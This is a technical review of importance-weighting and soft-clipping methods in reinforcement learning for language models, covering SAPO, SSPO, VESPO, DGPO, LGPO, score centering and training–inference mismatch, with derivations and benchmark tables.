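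Smooth gates are meant to give the early gains without the collapse. Most proposed methods also change how wide the gate is, how it treats positive and negative advantages, or how it combines tokens, so a better score doesn't by itself show that smoothness helped.

### SAPO's sigmoid gate

In November 2025, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, replaced the clipped ratio in GRPO's objective with a sigmoid curve. Their method, SAPO, comes from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. For a token with off-policy ratio $\rho$ it maximises $f(\rho)A$, where

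$$f(\rho)=\frac4\tau\,\sigma\big(\tau(\rho-1)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac1{1+e^{-u}},$$

and the temperature $\tau$ sets how narrow the gate is. Since $\nabla\rho=\rho\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient is

$$f'(\rho)\,\rho\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta,\qquad f'(\rho)=4\sigma(1-\sigma)=\operatorname{sech}^2\!\Big(\frac{\tau(\rho-1)}2\Big).$$

The gate $f'$ equals 1 at a ratio of 1 and falls towards zero roughly exponentially for large ratios. The factor $4/\tau$ keeps the peak at 1 for every temperature. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sigmoid without that factor, so its weight at a ratio of 1 is a quarter of the gate's sharpness. Making the gate sharper therefore also raises the effective learning rate.

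SAPO uses $\tau=1$ for positive advantages and $\tau=1.05$ for negative ones. The gate is about 0.94 for both at a ratio of 0.5. For positive and negative advantages respectively, it is about 0.79 and 0.77 at a ratio of 2, and about 0.07 and 0.06 at a ratio of 5. The table lists the gate times the ratio, which is the full weight on the log-probability gradient, alongside the weight under PPO's clip at $\epsilon=0.2$.

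| Ratio | SAPO, positive advantage | PPO, positive advantage | SAPO, negative advantage | PPO, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 0 | 1.54 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.29 | 5 |

SAPO differs from PPO in more than smoothness. It is much looser where PPO clips. Its gate is still 0.99 at the edges of PPO's clipping range, and the full weight keeps rising until the ratio reaches about 2. SAPO is also stricter than PPO on tokens with a negative advantage and a large ratio, where PPO has no limit.

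The separate temperatures make negative updates fade slightly faster. Gao and colleagues justify this by looking at the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. A positive update raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others. A negative update does the reverse, so it raises the logits of a huge number of tokens, most of them unsuitable. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because each logit rises in proportion to the token's current probability, so the logits of very unlikely tokens barely move.

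The main experiment compared SAPO with two baselines, GRPO with routing replay and GSPO. It used a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, trained on mathematics problems with four updates per batch. Both baselines collapsed early, while SAPO kept improving without routing replay and reached higher accuracy on AIME 2025 and two other competition sets. Gao and colleagues plot these results without giving numerical values, and say that all the methods may eventually become unstable. SAPO also beat both baselines on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which handles images as well as text, with two updates per batch and a mix of mathematics, coding and logic tasks.

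Gao and colleagues tested three temperatures for tokens with negative advantages. Training was most stable at 1.05, less stable at 1.0, and clearly unstable at 0.95. This is surprising because the three gates differ by only 0.002 at a ratio of 1.2. If the effect is real, it must come from rare tokens with large ratios. Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so part of the effect could be chance.

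"Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization" also argues that SAPO behaves like a method that applies one gate to each whole response. If the log-ratios within a response vary little, the average of its token gates is close to a single gate on the geometric-mean ratio, with an error of at most $\tau^2/4$ times the variance of the log-ratios. In more than 100,000 sequences from two models, that variance was usually below 0.02, which limits the error to about 0.005. But at a variance of 0.02, one standard deviation is a log-ratio of 0.14, which gives a gate of 0.995. On typical tokens, SAPO is therefore almost the same as training without a clip, and the gate matters only for outliers.

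None of these experiments compares a smooth gate with a hard one of the same width and symmetry. Even so, Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, found SAPO in three of seven open-source training frameworks. The first to add it did so eight days after SAPO was published.

### Does the shape of the gate matter?

*A Systematic Study of Gate Functions in Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Denisov, Glazyrina et al., February 2026) keeps SAPO's objective and changes only the gate function. A gate that decays polynomially leaves some weight on tokens with extreme importance ratios, while one that decays like a Gaussian removes them almost as completely as a hard clip does.

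The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on an equal mixture of GSM8K and DeepMath problems, with eight responses per question, each at most 512 tokens long, and two updates per batch. The table gives each gate's value at two ratios $\rho$, for a positive advantage and $\tau=10$, followed by accuracy in per cent. In the table, $u$ stands for $\tau(\rho-1)$.

| Gate | Formula for $f'$ | Decay | At ratio 1.2 | At ratio 2 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME |
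|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | – | – | 80.3 | 56.6 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, hard clip | – | – | 1 | 0 | 80.6 | 58.6 | 8.3 |
| Sigmoid (SAPO) | $\operatorname{sech}^2(u/2)$ | Exponential | 0.42 | 0.0002 | 82.2 | 57.8 | 8.3 |
| Error function | $e^{-u^2/2}$ | Gaussian | 0.14 | Almost 0 | 82.7 | 56.2 | 10.0 |
| Arctangent | $1/(1+u^2)$ | Polynomial | 0.20 | 0.01 | 82.3 | 55.8 | 5.0 |
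| Softsign | $(1+u^2)^{-3/2}$ | Polynomial | 0.09 | 0.001 | 82.8 | 57.2 | 5.0 |

The four smooth gates score within 0.6 points of each other on GSM8K, where sampling error alone is about one point. On MATH-500, the hard clip scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than all of them, but each score has a sampling error of about 2.2 points. The AIME scores are consistent with a set of 60 questions, where 5% is three correct answers and 10% is six. These results give no reason to prefer one kind of decay to another.

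These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of decay, because the same temperature gives the gates different widths. At $\tau=10$, the sigmoid gate falls to a half when the ratio is 0.18 away from 1, while the softsign gate falls to a half at 0.08. A cleaner test would match the widths first.

The gate's width had a much larger effect. With the error-function gate, training collapsed at a temperature of 1. Temperatures of 10 for positive advantages and 12 for negative ones gave the best reward, while 13 and 15 were too restrictive. Denisov and colleagues saw similar behaviour with the other gates, including SAPO's sigmoid. Their best temperature is about ten times SAPO's default and makes the gate narrower than PPO's band. Gao and colleagues trained stably at a temperature of 1, but their model, data and starting point were all different, so the reason isn't clear.

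In the training curves, the model learned the required answer format about four times as fast with smooth gates as with GRPO. GRPO reduced the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, while the smooth gates prevented this decline even at high temperatures.

### SSPO: token gates inside a sequence weight

SAPO weights each token separately, although the reward belongs to the whole response. Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026), in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, combine the token gates into one weight for the response by taking their geometric mean. For a response of $T$ tokens, SSPO maximises

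$$\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}f(\rho_t)\Big)^{1/T}A,\qquad f(\rho)=\exp\!\Big(\tau\arctan\frac{\log\rho}{\tau}\Big).$$

The gradient of token $t$ then has two weights. One is the geometric mean itself, which all the tokens share. The other belongs to the token:

$$\frac{f'(\rho_t)}{f(\rho_t)}\,\rho_t=\frac1{1+(\log\rho_t/\tau)^2}.$$

Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 100 and the rest have a ratio of 1. With $\tau=0.2$, the extreme token's own weight is 0.002, while the shared weight rises only to 1.0003. SSPO nearly removes the outlier and keeps the other 999 tokens, whereas GSPO would drop the whole response if the advantage is positive.

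The main experiment again used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K and DeepMath, and refreshed the sampler every two steps. One baseline, Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization (GMPO), takes a geometric mean of hard-clipped token ratios, so we can examine smoothness and averaging separately. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Method | Average over tokens | Token rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
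| GRPO | Arithmetic | Hard clip | 84.5 | 64.2 | 10.0 |
| SAPO | Arithmetic | Sigmoid gate | 82.8 | 58.6 | 10.0 |
| GMPO | Geometric | Hard clip | 88.8 | 65.0 | 13.3 |
| SSPO, sigmoid version | Geometric | Sigmoid gate | 89.2 | 64.8 | 16.7 |
| SSPO, final version | Geometric | Arctangent of log-ratio | 91.6 | 66.6 | 20.0 |

Replacing the hard clip with a sigmoid gate worsened results under the arithmetic mean and changed almost nothing under the geometric mean, apart from one more AIME question solved. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean helped with both the clip and the gate, so most of SSPO's lead over SAPO seems to come from the averaging. The final version gained about two more points on the larger sets, but Glazyrina and colleagues chose its gate from five candidates after seeing the results.

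SAPO may also have had poor settings. The paper lists three pairs of temperatures for it, and in each the negative temperature is lower, the arrangement Gao and colleagues found least stable. The paper may just list the two values in each pair in the wrong order. There is a similar doubt about SSPO's own temperatures. Glazyrina and colleagues set the negative temperature higher so that negative updates fade faster, but in SSPO's formula a higher temperature makes them fade more slowly.

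The two studies come from the same university and share three authors, a model and most of the training data, yet they rank GRPO and SAPO differently. Denisov and colleagues found SAPO ahead by 1.6 points on GSM8K, while Glazyrina and colleagues found GRPO ahead by 1.7 points on GSM8K and 5.6 on MATH-500. The later study tuned GRPO's clipping range and always took the most probable next token in evaluation, while the earlier one kept the range fixed and sampled tokens. Such differences seem to matter at least as much as the choice between a clip and a gate.

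Glazyrina and colleagues also tabulate scores for three Qwen3 models of up to 30 billion parameters, with the sampler refreshed every four steps. SSPO has the highest score in most columns. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 40.6% with SSPO, 37.9% with GSPO and 36.8% with SAPO. But in their limitations section they call this a "calibrated transfer study" and say that training was not completed in all settings, so I would give these figures little weight.

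### VESPO: a weight from a variational problem

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, go back to the full trajectory ratio $w=\prod_t\rho_t$ and derive a smooth weight for it. They start from the fact that any weighting function $\phi(w)$ implies a distribution. Weighting the sampler's trajectories by $\phi(w)$ is the same, up to a constant, as drawing them from

$$Q(y)=\frac{\mu(y)\,\phi(w(y))}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi(w)].$$

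One can therefore choose a good $Q$ first and read the weight off it. Shen and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, choose the $Q$ that solves

$$\min_Q\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,\mu)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[w]\le C.$$

The first term keeps $Q$ close to the sampler's distribution, so the available samples remain informative. The second moves it towards trajectories that are more probable under the trainer. Without the constraint, $\alpha=0$ gives the sampler's distribution and $\alpha=1$ gives the trainer's. The constraint limits variance because $\mathbb{E}_Q[w]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi(w)\,w]/Z$, which is approximately the average squared weight when $\phi(w)$ is close to the exact weight $w$.

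To solve the problem, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and $\gamma$ for the condition that $Q$ sums to 1, then set the derivative with respect to $Q(y)$ to zero:

$$\log Q-\log\mu+1-\alpha\log w+\lambda w+\gamma=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q\propto\mu\,w^\alpha e^{-\lambda w}.$$

So the weight is $w^\alpha e^{-\lambda w}$. VESPO rescales it to equal 1 at $w=1$:

$$\phi(w)=w^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-w)},$$

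with $(c_1,c_2)=(2,3)$ for positive advantages and $(3,2)$ for negative ones.

| Trajectory ratio | Exact weight | VESPO, positive advantage | VESPO, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

VESPO cuts the weight of a correct response to 0.20 once training has doubled its probability, but gives a wrong response whose probability has doubled slightly more than full weight. Like PPO, VESPO limits an update once the ratio has moved in the direction the update pushes it, but it does so gradually. Unlike PPO, it also removes updates whose ratios are extreme in the opposite direction.

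The theory determines the form of the weight but not its constants. In the derivation, $\alpha$ moves $Q$ from the sampler at 0 to the trainer at 1, but VESPO uses 2 and 3, which put $Q$ beyond the trainer. Shen and colleagues also chose $c_2$ by experiment instead of setting a limit $C$ and solving for $c_2$. They prove that $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi^2]\le ZKC$, where $K$ is the largest value of $\phi(w)/w$ and is finite only if $c_1\ge1$. Even without this bound, the average squared weight is below 1.6, because neither version of $\phi$ exceeds 1.25.

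A bounded weight can still be very small for most of a batch. In the Gaussian example with 10,000-token responses, the median trajectory ratio was 0.14. VESPO gives a response with that ratio a weight of 0.24 if it is correct and 0.014 if it is wrong, so when the lag is long, the model learns mostly from correct responses.

### How VESPO performs with stale samples

Shen and colleagues trained for 1,500 updates per run on DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. They varied staleness by making between 4 and 64 updates on each batch of samples. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

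| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 20.9 | 64.5 |
| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 16.5 | 61.8 |

The first row supports the finding by Gao and colleagues, who work at a different company, that SAPO beats GSPO with four updates per batch. With more staleness, SAPO failed badly. Shen and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, so the run that scored 16.5% did poorly throughout training, not just at the end.

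VESPO's lead was smaller on dense models, which have no expert routing. With eight updates per batch, it tied with SAPO at 60.9% on Qwen3-8B-Base and scored 28.3% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the best baseline, GRPO, scored 26.8%. After training on coding problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 63.0% of the problems in three test sets within ten attempts using VESPO and 61.8% using SAPO. Under engine mismatch, VESPO without any special correction matched GRPO with routing replay, and adding routing replay to VESPO improved it further.

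These comparisons don't isolate the effect of smoothness, because VESPO also differs from GRPO and SAPO in using whole trajectories, and from GSPO in not taking a root of the ratio. In two further tests, a smooth weight was not enough to keep training stable. When Shen and colleagues kept the smooth weight but divided the log-ratio by the response length, training collapsed at around step 350. When they used the parameters (2,3) for both signs of the advantage, training became unstable, and using (3,2) for both slowed it down.

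Shen and colleagues did not test a hard cut-off on the same trajectory ratio with the same asymmetry between correct and wrong responses. Among the methods they did test, smoothness predicts the ranking poorly. With eight updates per batch, BAPO, which clips hard but adjusts its bounds during training, reached 63.6%, 12 points above SAPO, which uses a smooth gate.

SAPO also ran at its default temperatures of 1 and 1.05. Denisov and colleagues saw collapse at a temperature of 1 with only two updates per batch, so a narrower gate might have kept SAPO stable for longer. The comparison shows that VESPO's settings tolerate staleness better than SAPO's defaults, but it doesn't show that VESPO's weight is better.

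Chen, Ban and Hsieh (September 2026) objected in *ReSPO* that VESPO neglects correct responses that have become improbable. At a trajectory ratio of 0.01, VESPO's weight for a correct response is 0.002, a fifth of the exact weight. ReSPO is also smooth but keeps some weight on such responses. It had a higher late-stage training score than VESPO in five of six settings with two Qwen3 models. Both weights are smooth, so the difference must come from something else, most obviously their values at very low ratios.

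### Weights that stay too large as tokens vanish

Some earlier "soft clipping" methods have the opposite problem at low ratios. *From log π to π* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, ACL 2026) examines CISPO and two related methods, GPPO and CE-GPPO. When a token has a negative advantage and its ratio has fallen below the band, CISPO and GPPO hold its weight at the band's lower edge, 0.8, and CE-GPPO holds it at a fixed fraction of that. Training therefore keeps lowering the token's probability, however small it already is.

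Fu and colleagues describe the fault by rewriting the update in terms of $\nabla\pi$, the gradient of the probability. Because $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, a constant weight of 0.8 on $\nabla\log\pi$ is a weight of $0.8/\pi$ on $\nabla\pi$, which grows without limit as $\pi$ approaches zero. The exact off-policy ratio gives $\nabla\pi$ a weight of $1/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which stays fixed.

The push on the token's logit stays near 0.8 when it should shrink to zero. The word "divergence" can mislead here because it refers to the ratio of the actual update to the correct one, not to the size of the push. Yu and colleagues' minimum weight of about one half, which ruined their smallest model, had the same effect.

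The remedy, Decoupled Gradient Policy Optimization (DGPO), leaves the exact ratio in place except where PPO would clip. There it uses two decaying weights on $\nabla\pi$. Converted back to weights on $\nabla\log\pi$, they are

$$\frac{\rho^{\,n+1}}{(1-\epsilon)^n}\ \text{ for low ratios with } A<0,\qquad (1+\epsilon)^{1/m}\rho^{\,1-1/m}\ \text{ for high ratios with } A>0.$$

Both meet the exact ratio at the edge of the band without a jump. The table uses $\epsilon=0.2$ and the settings that Fu and colleagues recommend, $n=1$ and $m=2$.

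| Ratio and advantage | Exact | PPO | CISPO | SAPO | DGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, negative | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 2, positive | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 5, positive | 5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 2.45 |

SAPO doesn't have the fault, because it multiplies its gate by the ratio, which takes the weight to zero. DGPO fixes the fault at low ratios. However, its weight for positive advantages still grows with the square root of the ratio, and negative advantages with high ratios keep the exact weight, so DGPO doesn't limit variance the way a cap does.

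Fu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models on mathematics problems with 16 updates per batch. They report accuracy as a percentage, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks with 32 samples per question.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4 | 58.9 |
| CISPO | 47.8 | 59.3 |
| GPPO | 45.6 | 55.0 |
| CE-GPPO | 49.2 | 59.0 |
| DGPO | 52.7 | 62.0 |

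At 14 billion parameters, DGPO scored 56.7% and GRPO 53.6%. CISPO, GPPO and CE-GPPO all eventually collapsed on the two smaller models. Shen and colleagues also saw CISPO collapse, at around step 280 with eight updates per batch, though they blame a lack of variance control over whole trajectories. SAPO was not among DGPO's baselines. The best values of $n$ and $m$ differed between the two smaller models, and Fu and colleagues compared these settings on AIME 2025, one of the six test benchmarks.

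The comparison between DGPO and GPPO comes close to isolating a single change. With $n=m=1$, the two methods have the same weights except at low ratios with negative advantages, where DGPO's weight decays and GPPO's stays at 0.8. On AIME 2025, this version of DGPO beat GRPO at both model sizes, while GPPO scored below GRPO by 4.2 points on the smaller model and 5.7 on the larger. Both weights are continuous at the edge of the band, so the gap in scores comes from how fast the weight falls once a token has become improbable.

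## When does importance weighting help, and when is it unnecessary?

Weighting by the off-policy ratio adds little when the trainer is only a few updates ahead of the sampler and a clip drops the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. It helps when the sampling and training engines compute different probabilities, although matching the sampling engine to the trainer or lowering the learning rate can make it unnecessary. It helps most when the sampler uses outdated model parameters, but it can fail once a few tokens dominate the weighted batch.

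### Nearly on-policy training

In GRPO the ratio has two functions. It multiplies each token's gradient, and it determines which tokens the clip drops. The gradient for one token is

$$m_t\,\rho_t\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise. In their November 2026 study *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang and colleagues removed $\rho_t$ and $m_t$ one at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown for 300 steps, with two updates per batch. Without the weight, training stayed stable and the model learned almost as well. Without the clip, training became unstable.

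Removing the weight also did no harm in DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO, which are variants of GRPO. How much the clip mattered depended on the method. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, ended with a reward of 0.74 in its normal form, 0.71 without the weight and 0.73 without the clip. Zhang and colleagues attribute its stability to smaller updates. Without a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, a method with neither a weight nor a clip collapsed within 120 to 180 steps in both of their runs.

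After two updates, most ratios are probably still close to 1, and the clip removes many of the others. Replacing a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 with 1 changes a token's gradient by at most a quarter. The experiment therefore shows that a weight adds little when ratios are already clipped, but not that large ratios are harmless. It also covers only policy lag, because the training software recomputed the old probabilities, which kept engine mismatch out of the ratio.

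Zhang and colleagues' own method, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), uses neither the weight nor the clip. It masks every response for which

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})>-0.15,$$

which means a geometric-mean token probability above 0.86. LGPO thus removes *likely* responses. The argument for doing so is that changing an outcome's probability from $p$ to $p+\delta$ changes the policy by a KL divergence of at least about $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$. For a change of 0.01, that is 0.0002 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0026 at $p=0.98$.

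The theorem's weak point is that an update doesn't change every probability by the same amount. If an update moves a token's logit by $h$, the probability changes by about $p(1-p)h$ and the divergence is about $p(1-p)h^2/2$, which is *smallest* near 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues respond that the AdamW optimiser makes update size largely independent of gradient size. But AdamW rescales the gradient of the whole batch, not of each token, so the theorem motivates the mask but doesn't justify it.

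The experiments support it better. Masking the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, and so did masking only the likely responses with positive advantages. Also masking responses with a geometric mean below 0.6 brought no benefit, with a reward of 0.71 compared with 0.72 without the extra masking. On Countdown, LGPO masked about a quarter of all tokens. Nearly half of these had an advantage of zero, so they contributed no gradient anyway, while 45% had a negative advantage and only 6% a positive one. In practice, LGPO mostly stops training from lowering the probability of tokens the model is confident about in responses that fail.

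Zhang and colleagues trained two models on mathematics for 500 steps, with four updates per batch. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight samples per question.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 64.4 | 29.2 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, LGPO | 65.2 | 30.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 26.0 |
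| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 73.0 | 38.2 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LGPO | 73.6 | 35.0 | 17.9 | 9.6 | 34.0 |

LGPO and GRPO are about equally accurate. LGPO took 2.85 hours per pass through the data, compared with 3.37 for GRPO, because it skips recomputing the old probabilities. The saving would be smaller against a system that reuses the probabilities the sampler recorded. Importance weighting was unnecessary even with 16 updates per batch on Countdown, where LGPO ended with a reward of 0.76 and GRPO with 0.66. Adding GRPO's clipped ratio to LGPO lowered its reward to 0.70.

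### Does on-policy training need a clip?

With a single update per batch, GRPO's ratio is always 1, so clipping has no effect. On Countdown, this on-policy version improved at first and then collapsed within 800 steps, while LGPO stayed stable. With a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO still collapsed at about step 900. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GRPO failed because nothing limited how far the policy could move.

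Engine mismatch is another possible cause. The ratio was 1 only because the training software computed both probabilities, but different software sampled the responses. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests what happens without that difference by introducing VeXact, a sampling engine that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. VeXact runs the same model code as the trainer and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

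The comparison used REINFORCE, with one update per batch and no clip. When the widely used engine vLLM generated the responses, Qwen3-30B-A3B began to degrade after 280 steps, and its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact. Training can therefore be stable with a ratio of 1 and no clip. Zhang and colleagues used different models and tasks, so this doesn't prove that engine mismatch caused the collapse they saw. However, their experiments can't rule it out.

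### Engine mismatch without a stale sampler

The VeXact experiments also show that weighting can help. Under GRPO with four updates per batch, Qwen3-1.7B held a training reward of about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, the reward fell to almost zero if the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, and to about 0.4 if it used the sampler's own. Results were similar with two more random seeds and with a Llama model. Combining capped token weights with dropping whole responses that had a large accumulated mismatch brought training close to the VeXact result. Dropping responses alone worked less well.

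When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the usual estimates of KL divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so they gave no early warning.

How can tiny numerical differences do so much damage? Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a term they call drift. Write $s$ for the gradient of a token's log-probability, known as its *score*, and $\mu$ for the sampler. After any given prefix, the average update is

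$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(R,s)}_{\text{signal}},\qquad \bar s=\mathbb{E}_\mu[s].$$

If the sampler and trainer assign the same probabilities, the average score $\bar s$ is zero. Suppose instead that there are two possible tokens, and the trainer gives each a probability of 0.5 but the sampler picks the first with probability 0.6. With a single logit, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. If every response earns a reward of 1, neither token is better, yet the average update is $0.6\times0.5-0.4\times0.5=0.1$ in favour of the first token. If the sampler's numerical error still favours that token after it receives the new weights, the next update pushes the same way and the bias accumulates.

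Score centering subtracts $\bar s$ from every score. In the example, the scores become 0.4 and −0.6, which average zero over the sampler's choices. Exact importance weights also remove the drift, but they can be huge for rare tokens, and capping them brings back some of the drift. Centering needs no ratios, but some error remains because it measures the relation between reward and score over the sampler's choices instead of the trainer's.

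Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because the advantages average zero over all the responses to a question but not after each prefix. A prefix that already contains a mistake usually leads to a low reward, so drift pushes the trainer away from the sampler after such a prefix.

Computing $\bar s$ exactly requires the sampler's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Marek and Ryabinin estimate that storing them would take 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each. They store only the probabilities of the 128 most probable tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer. In their tests, this worked as well as exact centering.

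Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base was trained on mathematics in several settings, with the sampler storing its numbers at lower precision in each. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, even uncorrected training was stable for 800 steps and reached 58% accuracy on the training questions. When the sampler also stored its memory of earlier tokens in 4-bit form, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, but centering reached 52% and capped weights 51%. These two methods differed clearly only in the harshest setting, with 8-bit and 4-bit integers, where centering reached 30% and capped weights 12%. All the other methods ended below 5%.

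Surprisingly, uncorrected training did not degrade with 8-bit sampling here, whereas training with the same base architecture degraded with ordinary vLLM in the VeXact experiments. Response length may partly explain this, because Marek and Ryabinin deliberately used short sequences while the VeXact runs allowed 20,480 tokens. The training data also differed. Mismatch may take longer to cause visible damage in some settings than in others.

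### Removing the cause instead of reweighting

An exact sampling engine removes engine mismatch completely but is somewhat slower, because it can't use the fastest order of operations for each batch. Remedies with less overhead adjust the learning rate, the number format or the routing of tokens to experts.

In *Beyond Precision*, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with one update per batch collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch between the engines widened. Reducing the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch but slowed learning. In theory, the expected progress from one step is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the loss from noise and squared bias is proportional to its square. Dividing the rate by ten therefore makes progress per step about ten times smaller and that loss a hundred times smaller.

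The proposed schedule starts at the full rate and halves it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. The recommended interval is 1.8 times the step at which response length jumps, which in these runs was a rise from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump came at about step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps prevented collapse, and halving every 250 only delayed it. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the jump came at about step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The recommendation rests on these two models and three settings for each.

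Combining weighting with scheduling also helped. A token-level cap at 2 prevented collapse without any schedule, and adding the schedule raised validation accuracy further. A token-level mask at the same threshold did not prevent collapse, but the schedule did.

Another remedy is to replace BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, with FP16, which has a narrower range but finer steps. Marek and Ryabinin note that this greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it. In *Beyond Precision*, however, training collapsed with FP16 much as it had with BF16, and the learning-rate schedule stabilised it. FP16 alone also did little for the three models in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

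Routing replay removes some of the largest jumps in probability but leaves ordinary rounding differences. It prevented an early collapse in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. Marek and Ryabinin left it out of their 30-billion-parameter runs, though they say using it would be preferable in practice. Routing replay could therefore have prevented part of what they corrected by centering or weighting.

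### Lag and engine mismatch as separate terms

When the sampler uses old weights, more precise arithmetic can't eliminate the difference between its token probabilities and the trainer's. *BAPO* (2025) found that as samples became older, GRPO's policy lost variety faster, clipping removed more tokens and training became less stable.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured lag and engine mismatch separately by running one extra pass through the trainer with the sampler's old weights. With an 8-bit sampler, engine mismatch changed a token's log-probability by about 0.02 throughout training, while the lag of a stale sampler grew a hundredfold.

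*Beyond Precision*, by contrast, reports that engine mismatch grew during training. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues trained for 40 steps with responses of at most 377 tokens, whereas the growth in *Beyond Precision* came at around step 300 with much longer responses. *Beyond Precision* also sums mismatch over each response, so longer responses raise the figure even if the error per token is constant.

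Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, with three runs per method and, for most methods, one update per batch. The stale sampler kept its initial parameters for all 40 steps. In the table, *deviation* is the KL divergence from a model trained on-policy, divided by the divergence between two on-policy runs, so a value near 1 means the method did as well as on-policy training. Accuracy is measured at the end of training, in per cent. The importance weights are token ratios capped at 2.

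| Method | 8-bit sampler: deviation | Accuracy | Stale sampler: deviation | Accuracy | Both: deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 26.4 | 345 | 0.2 | 107 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 14.3 | 26.2 | 699 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Importance weights | 0.74 | 43.2 | 4.5 | 20.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 28.1 | 18.4 |
| Weights and centering | 1.11 | 46.0 | 2.1 | 32.0 | 2.6 | 30.5 |

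On-policy training raised the score from 8.2% to 46.5%. With only 64 test problems, differences of two or three points mean little. When engine mismatch was the only problem, either importance weights or centering was enough. With a stale sampler, weights did better than centering, and using both did best. Marek and Ryabinin found the same when they refreshed the sampler only every 64 steps.

When both problems were present, the results looked much like those for the stale sampler, so lag was the bigger problem, and fixing only the engine would have left most of the damage. Centering still improved on weights alone.

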